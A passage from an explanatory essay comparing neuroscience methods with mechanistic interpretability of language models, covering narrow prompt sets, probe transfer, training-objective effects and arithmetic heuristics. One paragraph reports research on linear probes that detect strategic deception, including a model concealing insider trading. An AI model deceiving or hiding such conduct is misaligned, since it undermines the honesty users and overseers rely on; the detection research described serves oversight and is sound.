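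They also argue that a fairly small sample of neurons can reveal the shape of the activity, as long as the activity is spread over many neurons. For the sphere task, they estimate that 300 neurons would be enough to measure the distances between patterns to within 20%. Circuit researchers can record every neuron, but they still can't see activity that their prompts never produce.

### When low dimension reveals something about the circuit

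A simple task does not guarantee low-dimensional activity in every circuit. The formula depends on the scales over which the activity changes, which researchers have to measure in the neurons. If monkey H's activity had changed every 30 milliseconds, the ceiling for the same task would have been about 44. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli says that dimensionality reflects both the complexity of the task and how the brain encodes it.

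A dimension close to the ceiling is weak evidence about how a circuit works. Gao and colleagues show that random activity with no structure except smoothness also reaches the ceiling.

A dimension far below both the ceiling and the number of recorded neurons would be more interesting. If monkey H's activity had a dimension of 2 instead of 7.1, neither the task nor the smoothness would explain it, so some property of the circuit would have to be restricting the activity. Gao and colleagues simulated a network whose activity is restricted in this way. Its ceiling is high because it responds quickly and they recorded it for a long time, but its connections amplify a few patterns of activity and suppress the rest.

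### Natural images and mice without a task

In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at about 2,800 natural images. The variance of the neurons' activity fell slowly across directions, with the nth direction having roughly 1/n times the variance of the first. If 10,000 directions followed this rule exactly, the participation ratio would be about 58.

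Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that noise had biased the original estimate. In their reanalysis, the variance of the smaller directions fell off about 20% more steeply, which makes the activity simpler than Stringer and colleagues thought. But about ten directions still accounted for only 30% of the variance, whereas in monkey H about seven were probably enough for 80%.

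This comparison is imperfect because the animals, brain areas and recording methods all differed. A better test would show different stimuli to the same neurons, but researchers would still have to decide what makes a stimulus complex. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* counts the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the pixel variance in three movies: 24 for striped patterns, 64 for natural scenes and 459 for random noise. By that measure, the noise is about seven times as complex as the natural scenes, though it contains much less to recognize. Circuit researchers who want more varied prompts have the same problem, since random words would add variety without testing much more of what the model can do.

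Stringer's group also recorded mice that had no task and could run on a floating ball. The researchers split the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns in one group that matched patterns in the other, then checked the matches on a separate part of the recording. They found about 100 reliable dimensions, but this count isn't a participation ratio, so it can't be compared directly with the monkeys' figures. Sixteen dimensions of facial movement predicted 31% of the reliable variance, compared with 17% for running, whisking and pupil size together.

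A standard analysis would remove much of this activity by averaging over trials. If a mouse moves its face differently on each trial, most of the related activity cancels out. Gao and colleagues' ceiling applies only to the average, so the mouse results don't contradict it. But they show that an experimenter who controls the task tightly and averages over trials can miss much of what the neurons are doing.

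### Computations with little variance

Even if the task is varied enough, a low participation ratio can hide directions in which the activity varies only slightly. If one direction has a variance of 90 and 100 others have 0.1 each, the participation ratio is about 1.2, even though the activity varies in 101 directions and the small ones may be essential.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found something similar in artificial networks. They trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was what value one entry had, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The trained networks answered both perfectly on new lists.

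But when the researchers plotted one network's activity along the two directions in which it varied most, they saw two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question. The answer to the hard question made almost no difference to the plot, because the network encoded it in directions with less variance. Someone who looked only at the plot would probably conclude that the network had learned only the easy question. Training the networks on the hard question first reduced the difference in variance but did not eliminate it.

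Jonas and Kording extracted six patterns from the microprocessor, and these could have left out important computations for the same reason. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) raises the related concern that earlier studies of the human brain had concentrated on the directions with the most variance.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

Circuit researchers can test their explanations by checking whether a simplified network still does the task. Dan Friedman and colleagues (2023) examined this kind of check in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal activity by keeping only the directions in which it varied most or by grouping similar states.

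The simplified networks matched the originals closely on the kinds of data used in training but less closely on new kinds, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes the simplified network failed on new data that the original could handle, and sometimes it did better than the original, which also makes it a poor explanation of how the original works.

The two-digit adder shows how this can happen. In 12 of its 16 possible sums, the right-hand digits don't produce a carry. If a researcher records the adder only on those 12, the carry is always 0, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variance will discard it. The resulting simplified adder gets those 12 sums right and the other four wrong.

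The data can also affect how researchers label a neuron, because they often choose the label by reading the sentences that activate the neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences might share one obvious theme in one collection and a different theme in another. They attributed this partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of English.

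The label a neuron gets can depend on what varies in the text used to study it. For example, suppose a neuron adds together its responses to sports and to dates. In a collection of sports reports, every sentence is about sports, so the sentences that activate it most are the ones with dates, and it looks like a date detector. In a history book where every sentence has a date, the same neuron looks like a sports detector.

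These networks are small and old by current standards, but researchers have since run similar tests on larger ones. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Lovis Heindrich and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features and probes could detect, from Gemma 2's activations, whether a question is answerable. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. The features transferred inconsistently between datasets, and the probes' performance on new datasets also varied widely.

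Other probes have transferred well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading. A randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. The researchers still considered the probes too unreliable for a robust defense against deception.

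A result from a narrow dataset sometimes holds on other data, but nobody can tell from the original dataset alone whether it will. Even when a probe transfers, it shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that models can encode properties of language that their task doesn't require.

### From the dimension of activity to the size of a circuit

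Gao and colleagues proved a result about the dimension of activity. By analogy, it is plausible that researchers find small circuits because they use narrow sets of prompts, but the result does not prove this.

The proof applies to neural networks only in a limited way. For a finite set of stimuli, the NTC is the number of stimuli. The four "Mary and John" prompts in the factorial example therefore can't produce activity with a dimension above 4 at any one token position, however large the network is. With 1,000 prompts, the ceiling is 1,000, which doesn't constrain GPT-2 small, because its residual stream has only 768 dimensions per token.

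The version for smoothly varying tasks gives a much tighter ceiling for the monkeys, but it is hard to apply to prompts because no name is halfway between "Mary" and "John" in the way that a direction can be halfway between two reaches. Researchers could still compare the participation ratio on a narrow set of prompts with the ratio on ordinary text, but they would not have a comparable ceiling for either.

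Dimension and circuit size also measure different things. If 100 neurons all carry the same signal, their activity is one-dimensional, but a circuit might include all 100. Conversely, a single attention head in GPT-2 small can write to the residual stream in up to 64 dimensions.

When researchers use resample ablation to find a circuit, they miss any component whose activation doesn't vary across the prompts. A narrow dataset can therefore hide parts that would matter on other prompts, as it hid the adder's carry. But a circuit found on a narrow dataset can still be large, because the search may also include parts that the task doesn't need, as it apparently did for the arithmetic circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

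Researchers could test the analogy by gradually adding new kinds of prompts to a dataset. After each addition, they would look for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed faithfulness, say 85%, on each kind of prompt separately. If the circuit kept growing, its original size would mostly reflect the original prompts. If it stopped growing even though the added prompts kept placing new demands on the model, its small size would be evidence about the model, much as a dimension far below the ceiling is evidence about a brain circuit. The failed transfers between templates suggest that many circuits would grow at first, though sequence completion might be an exception.

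## The proposal to study behavior before mechanism

If a narrow task can affect which parts of a system researchers find, it may help to work out what the system does, and in what steps, before looking inside it. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues recommend this order for research on brains. They complain that neuroscientists have powerful new tools for recording and silencing neurons but often treat behavior as "a hasty add-on".

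### The case for starting with behavior

Their argument has five premises:

1. A brain can produce many patterns of activity that it never uses in natural life.
2. Different patterns, or different circuits, can produce the same behavior.
3. The same pattern can serve different behaviors.
4. An unnatural task can evoke activity that no natural behavior uses.
5. Showing that a circuit causes a behavior doesn't explain how it produces the behavior.

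The proposal is that researchers should usually break a behavior into its component processes before they look for the circuits that carry out those processes.

Weakly electric fish show how a poorly chosen stimulus can mislead researchers. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they generate. Researchers typically distorted the field across the whole fish. But prey distorts only a small patch of the field, and the fish treat wide distortions as signals from other fish. After careful studies of how the fish catch prey, researchers tried local distortions and discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles local and wide distortions differently.

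Krakauer and colleagues' best example of studying behavior before mechanism is the research on how barn owls locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along lines with different delays to detectors that respond when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the detector whose left line is 100 microseconds slower responds most, so the most active detector indicates the sound's direction. Researchers who knew to look for this arrangement later found much of it in the owl's brain. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and a different circuit.

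The last premise concerns what counts as an explanation. Loss of dopamine makes people with Parkinson's disease move slowly, but that fact alone doesn't explain why. Behavioral experiments suggested that the patients lack an unconscious motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort against accuracy differently. This idea led researchers to experiment on mice, where they found cells that track the vigor of a movement. Silencing those cells reduced the vigor.

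Krakauer and colleagues still see a use for interventions, as the mouse experiments show. They call for "a more pluralistic notion of neuroscience", in which behavioral work provides understanding and interventions test causes. They claim only that behavior should come first in most cases.

### Marr's levels and the mirror neurons

Krakauer and colleagues build on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries it out.

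Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recall Marr's example of a cash register in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The problem the register solves is addition, since shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items are scanned in. One algorithm adds the digits from right to left and carries, as the two-digit adder does. Gears or transistors could implement this algorithm.

Marr thought it much harder to infer an algorithm from the hardware than from an analysis of the problem it solves. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

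Krakauer and colleagues use mirror neurons as their example of what goes wrong. These neurons were first found in the premotor cortex of monkeys, and they fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do so. Many researchers concluded from this that the watching monkey understands the other's intention, although the experiments included no separate behavioral test of understanding. The researchers had mistaken an interpretation for a result. Krakauer and colleagues add that evidence from human patients doesn't support that interpretation.

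Someone could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose a feature is active both when the model gives a false answer and when it reads a story about a liar. Calling the feature "intent to deceive" would require independent evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone, for example that it gave the false answer only when it stood to gain by doing so. Without such evidence, the feature might just as well represent the topic of lying.

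### What a better study of the games would have found

Krakauer and colleagues read the chip study as showing that researchers can intervene in a system at will and still not understand it. They also object that the study's behavior, ten seconds of a game without a player, is only a fragment of activity. They doubt that a full recording of a person playing would have helped, because the researchers had no hypothesis about the behavior to test. They suggest that an engineer copying the machine would first study the objects on the screen, the scoring and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them.

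Studying the game's behavior first would probably help researchers find out how the machine keeps score, but it is unlikely to reveal the processor's design. The same games have run on other processors, so Donkey Kong does not require this particular one. A perfect analysis of the game would mostly explain the game's program. To learn how the processor fetches and carries out instructions, researchers would have to compare what it does across many programs.

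In 1973, the cognitive scientist Allen Newell made a related complaint about psychology in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a commentary on the papers of a symposium. He considered the papers among the best work in the field, but they left him "half distressed and half confused". Psychologists would discover a phenomenon, run follow-up experiments and frame the explanation as a choice between two opposites, such as serial and parallel processing. Newell saw progress on single phenomena but none towards a unified theory.

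His complaint also applies to behavior-first research, because researchers can decompose one behavior after another without the results ever forming a coherent whole. According to a 2015 post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, he spent much of his later career on one of the remedies he had proposed, "one program for many tasks". He worked on such a program, SOAR, until his death in 1992.

A large language model is one program for many tasks, but it isn't the remedy Newell had in mind, because nobody wrote down how it works. Circuit research therefore risks repeating the pattern he described by finding one circuit for names, another for years and another for capital cities. Merullo and colleagues' work on attention heads that do the same job in two tasks is closer to what he wanted, since a description of a head that holds across tasks can become part of a general account.

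### What behavior leaves open

The second premise also counts against Krakauer and colleagues' own proposal. If several circuits can produce the same behavior, nobody can tell from the behavior alone which one produced it. Owls and gerbils both turn toward sounds, but even a perfect description of that ability wouldn't show which algorithm either animal uses. Jeffress's model fit the owl but not the gerbil, and researchers had to examine both animals' brains to find that out.

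*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about networks. It cites research by Zhong and colleagues, who trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that networks with the same ability can learn different algorithms.

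Krakauer and colleagues can reply that researchers use behavior to propose candidate algorithms and neural experiments to choose between them. This is reasonable, and it is what happened with the owl, but it works only if the right algorithm is among the candidates.

The behavioral categories may also be wrong. Vilas and colleagues describe a model that labels pictures of cats and dogs as animals. It may have learned something general about animals, or may rely on the backgrounds in its training photographs. In the second case, someone who breaks "animal recognition" into steps would be analyzing an ability the model doesn't have.

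Research on the brain can correct such categories. H.M.'s selective memory loss helped persuade psychologists that "memory" isn't a single ability. His case doesn't clearly favor studying either behavior or mechanism first, because surgery created the deficit but it took behavioral tests to show which abilities he had kept. Vilas and colleagues conclude more generally that findings at any level should prompt researchers to revise their accounts of the others.

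The evidence for the proposal is also limited. Krakauer and colleagues chose four research programs in which behavioral work succeeded, and they don't count the cases in which years of it produced nothing useful. They say it is hard to imagine learning as much about the owl from recording and anatomy alone. This may well be true, but it is a judgment about what would have happened without the behavioral work.

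One of their four programs supports a narrower claim much better. Detailed behavioral experiments showed that when people adapt to a disturbance, such as a rotated view of their own hand movements, several learning processes contribute, including reward-based learning and deliberate strategies. A neuroscientist who didn't know this might see only a single process that learns from errors and attribute the whole improvement to one circuit. The balance among the processes also changes with the instructions and feedback, so a small change in the experiment can alter the mechanism behind a similar performance, just as a change in prompt wording can alter the circuit a neural network uses.

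### The natural behavior of a language model

Researchers who apply the proposal to a language model have to decide what the model's natural behavior is. Krakauer and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't call an animal's response to a stimulus "behavior" until they know how it matters to the animal's natural life. A model has no natural life in this sense. The nearest equivalent is probably its training, which strengthens whatever improves the model's score.

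By this standard, the most obvious candidate is predicting the next word in the training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from this task because it is the main problem language models are trained to solve. The paper compares this approach to studying birds that bury seeds. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds.

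This candidate fits GPT-2 and other base models well because they had no training beyond text prediction, but it fits chatbots less well. McCoy and colleagues set later training aside, arguing that the prediction phase is much longer and so probably matters more to a model's basic nature. That was a reasonable starting point in 2023, but a short phase of training can still have a large effect on behavior. The candidate is also very broad. "Predicting internet text" covers recipes, court rulings and computer code, so researchers still have to divide it into behaviors they can study.

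Conversation with users is a better behavior to study in a chatbot, because later training selects for it and it is what the public encounters. Vilas and colleagues argue that a proposed mechanism should explain behavior under such natural conditions, where people phrase requests in far more varied ways than experimenters do. But conversations are hard to turn into experiments, because they rarely have one right answer and no two are alike.

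Templated test prompts are the least natural of the three, because neither phase of training selects for completing thousands of sentences about giving someone a drink. They can still be useful, because an artificial stimulus can evoke a natural behavior. Researchers first produced the "jamming avoidance response" of electric fish by recording a fish's field and playing it back at a slightly different frequency. The fish changed its own frequency, as two fish do when their signals interfere with each other.

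Research on larval zebrafish suggests a way to check whether a template does this too. These fish turn their eyes inward only when they hunt, so researchers who show them artificial prey on a screen can tell from their eyes whether they treat it as real. Circuit researchers could likewise record what the Name Mover Heads do when names recur in ordinary stories, and check whether the IOI template produces the same activity.

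Text prediction is the natural behavior of a base model, so results from templated prompts need to be checked against ordinary text. Conversation is a better candidate for a chatbot's natural behavior, but the chatbot's early training on text prediction may still explain some of its odd mistakes.

### Predictions from the training objective

McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict such mistakes. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is likely text. Likely inputs might also help, though they expected a weaker effect. They predicted these effects even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

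Bayes' rule shows why it might matter anyway. Suppose a model has to decode a message in which each letter has been shifted along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. Then

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

With perfect decoding, the first term on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so the second term has no effect. But suppose the model decodes imprecisely, and the first term favors the correct answer over a more fluent sentence by only 20 to 1. If the fluent sentence is 100 times more probable as English, the two terms together favor it by 5 to 1.

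GPT-4 made this kind of mistake. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the message used a shift of 13, which is far more common online than a shift of 12. When the same sentence used a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English with a similar shape but a quite different meaning.

The effects appeared in several other tasks:

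| Task for GPT-4 | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (likely or unlikely answer) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (likely or unlikely answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |
| Count letters (answer is 30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |

For example, GPT-4 gave the right answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is common in the training text.

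These figures come from older models, but the effects persisted in the next generation. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which writes hidden reasoning before it answers. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

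o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer second-letter task. Token counts are a modern version of Donders's reaction times. Behavioral studies need such measures as well as scores, because accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, varied both the shift and the text. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 25 texts of each kind to decode at each shift:

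| Text to recover | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the differences to memorized examples, because a shift of 3 is the most common of these online. In this test, the common shift helped only with English words. On nonsense words, the three scores differ by at most three texts out of 25. This fits their suggestion that the model had memorized the coded forms of particular English words. It fits less well with the idea that the model had learned a better general method for a shift of 3.

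McCoy and colleagues' prediction from the training objective was a real success because they derived it before running their experiments. The o1 results are a weaker test. They attribute o1's improvements to training for reasoning and its remaining weaknesses to text prediction. That explanation is plausible, but it would have fitted almost any mixture of improvement and weakness. For a stricter test, researchers would have to predict the size of the effect after a given amount of each kind of training.

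### Addition by many heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside models to find out whether they do arithmetic with a general algorithm, as children do when they add in columns, or have memorized the answers. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and their prompts had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =". All numbers, including the answers, were between 0 and 1,000, because the model reads each of these as a single token. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

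Activation patching revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when everything else was mean-ablated. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these blocks were enough for high faithfulness.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one number in the pair was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because each neuron follows a rough rule and none calculates the answer.

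A simplified example shows how rough rules can give an exact answer. Suppose four rules are active for 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every number that fits it:

- The result is between 150 and 180.
- The result is between 130 and 160.
- The result is even.
- The result ends in 8.

Only 158, the correct answer, gets four points. Numbers such as 148, 156 and 168 get three. Removing the rule about even numbers doesn't change the answer, because every number that ends in 8 is even. Removing any of the other three rules produces a tie.

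Nikankin and colleagues found a similar partial loss when they ablated the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts the heuristic applied to, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy fell much further when they ablated neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given prompt than when they ablated the same number of neurons from other heuristics.

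This is good evidence that the heuristics matter where they are supposed to, but weaker evidence that they are the whole mechanism. The researchers defined the types of heuristic by looking at the plots, and counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the expected pattern. They classified 91% of the important neurons, but acknowledge that people tend to see their own categories in a model.

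### Whether behavior predicted the mechanism

In this case, researchers found the mechanism before they explained the behavior. Column addition, a memorized table and a bag of heuristics should all give correct answers to small sums. McCoy and colleagues had predicted that models would do better on familiar calculations, but that prediction doesn't favor heuristics over a table. Nikankin and colleagues didn't start with heuristics as a hypothesis either. They asked whether the model uses an algorithm or memory, the kind of either-or question Newell disliked, and concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere in between.

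Errors could have provided better behavioral evidence, but the researchers excluded them when they searched for the circuit. If a model adds in columns and sometimes forgets to carry, it might answer 47 + 38 with 75 instead of 85. This error alone wouldn't rule out heuristics, since a rule about the last digit could be right while the rules about size were wrong. But answering 47 + 32 with 89 instead of 79 would count against a forgotten carry, because there is nothing to carry. A researcher could have collected thousands of such errors without examining the model's internals.

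This would still have required someone to think of heuristics. Looking inside the model suggested them, much as Krakauer and colleagues say behavior suggested the algorithm in the owl.

Knowing the mechanism didn't make the errors easy to predict either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower. Because the difference is fairly small, the heuristics only partly explain why the model gets one sum right and another wrong.

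The evidence from language models therefore supports a weaker version of Krakauer and colleagues' proposal. Analyzing the training objective led to correct predictions about behavior, but researchers had to look inside the model to learn how it adds. Before looking, they could have worked out which errors each possible mechanism would produce.

### Working with or without a theory

Interpretability researchers have a similar dispute. In an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, Chris Olah describes mechanistic interpretability as "a bottom up approach, studying small pieces without an a priori theory". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts this approach with methods that start from a human concept, such as honesty, and look for it in the model. Working without a theory is attractive because a wrong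 theory can't mislead the researcher.

The addition study shows what this approach can do. Nikankin and colleagues found the heuristics by plotting what individual neurons respond to, and a search for the steps of column addition might have missed them. But they still started with assumptions. They chose the task, the number range and the neuron as the unit of analysis, and they left out wrong answers. Vilas and colleagues object to Olah's approach because, they argue, researchers always make such choices and can test only the ones they state.

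Vilas and colleagues propose that researchers work at four levels at once. They keep Marr's three and insert a level for primitives, the basic operations from which a model builds its algorithms. Their example is recalling that Paris is the capital of France:

| Level | Description for recalling a fact |
|---|---|
| Computational | Given a subject and a relation, supply the missing attribute |
| Algorithmic | Boost attributes linked to the subject and to the relation, combine the boosts, and pick the highest |
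| Primitives | A memory that detects a pattern and outputs associated information |
| Implementation | MLP blocks or attention layers that act as such a memory |

(David Poeppel is an author of both this proposal and Krakauer and colleagues' paper, so their agreement on Marr isn't independent support for it.)

The framework makes researchers state the easily missed point that "Llama adds" is too broad a description at the computational level, because addition is defined for all whole numbers and the study covers only those up to 1,000. It also makes them consider how lower-level details constrain the algorithm. Llama 3 reads 226 as one token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that column addition needs. Considering this at the start would have given researchers a reason to doubt column addition before they patched anything. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read one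 digit at a time might work differently.

Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which a false explanation would probably fail. Sorting neurons into heuristics isn't a severe enough test by itself. Nikankin and colleagues mention a pattern in which a neuron is active when both numbers are odd. In the two-digit binary adder, both numbers are odd exactly when the right-hand digits produce a carry. Someone who applied the same sorting method to that adder might therefore label its carry a heuristic, even though the adder follows an algorithm.

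To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how the parts depend on one another. In the adder, the carry affects the answer only by changing the digits to its left. In a pure bag of heuristics, each neuron would support certain answers independently of the others. Hu and colleagues make it a separate principle that researchers should test how functions are organized after identifying what each part does. Many of the neurons in Llama raise the scores of possible answers directly, which is evidence against a simple carry. But others, which respond to only one of the two numbers, seem to supply information for later steps. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations measured accuracy, which doesn't show how the neurons affect one another.

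Another of Hu and colleagues' principles is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. The addition study shows why. Most MLP blocks take part in arithmetic, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to that operator. Nikankin and colleagues therefore switched from one circuit for arithmetic to four. If they had studied only whole blocks, they would have concluded that addition and subtraction share nearly all their components.

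Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsidering the unit. The bag of heuristics does fairly well by this standard. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results in three other models, and they tracked how the heuristics developed during training in one of them, Pythia 6.9B. At earlier stages of training, neurons that the final model also uses accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. But all these tests used short sums with single-token numbers, so they show stability across models and training but not across kinds of arithmetic.

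Unlike Krakauer and colleagues, Hu and colleagues don't require researchers to study behavior before mechanism. Their principles would allow Nikankin and colleagues to start from neurons, as long as they then tested the organization and reconsidered whether neurons were the right unit. This seems the most realistic approach for language models, because an ablation takes seconds and a researcher can switch between behavior and mechanism many times in a day. Neuroscientists have a stronger reason to plan the behavioral work first, because animal experiments are slow and often impossible to repeat.

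The adder also suggests a test that researchers could run now under either approach. They could train one small network to add by carrying and another to add by independent rules, then have someone apply the sorting method to both without knowing which is which. If the method finds a bag of heuristics in both, its result for Llama would be weak evidence about whether the model uses an algorithm.
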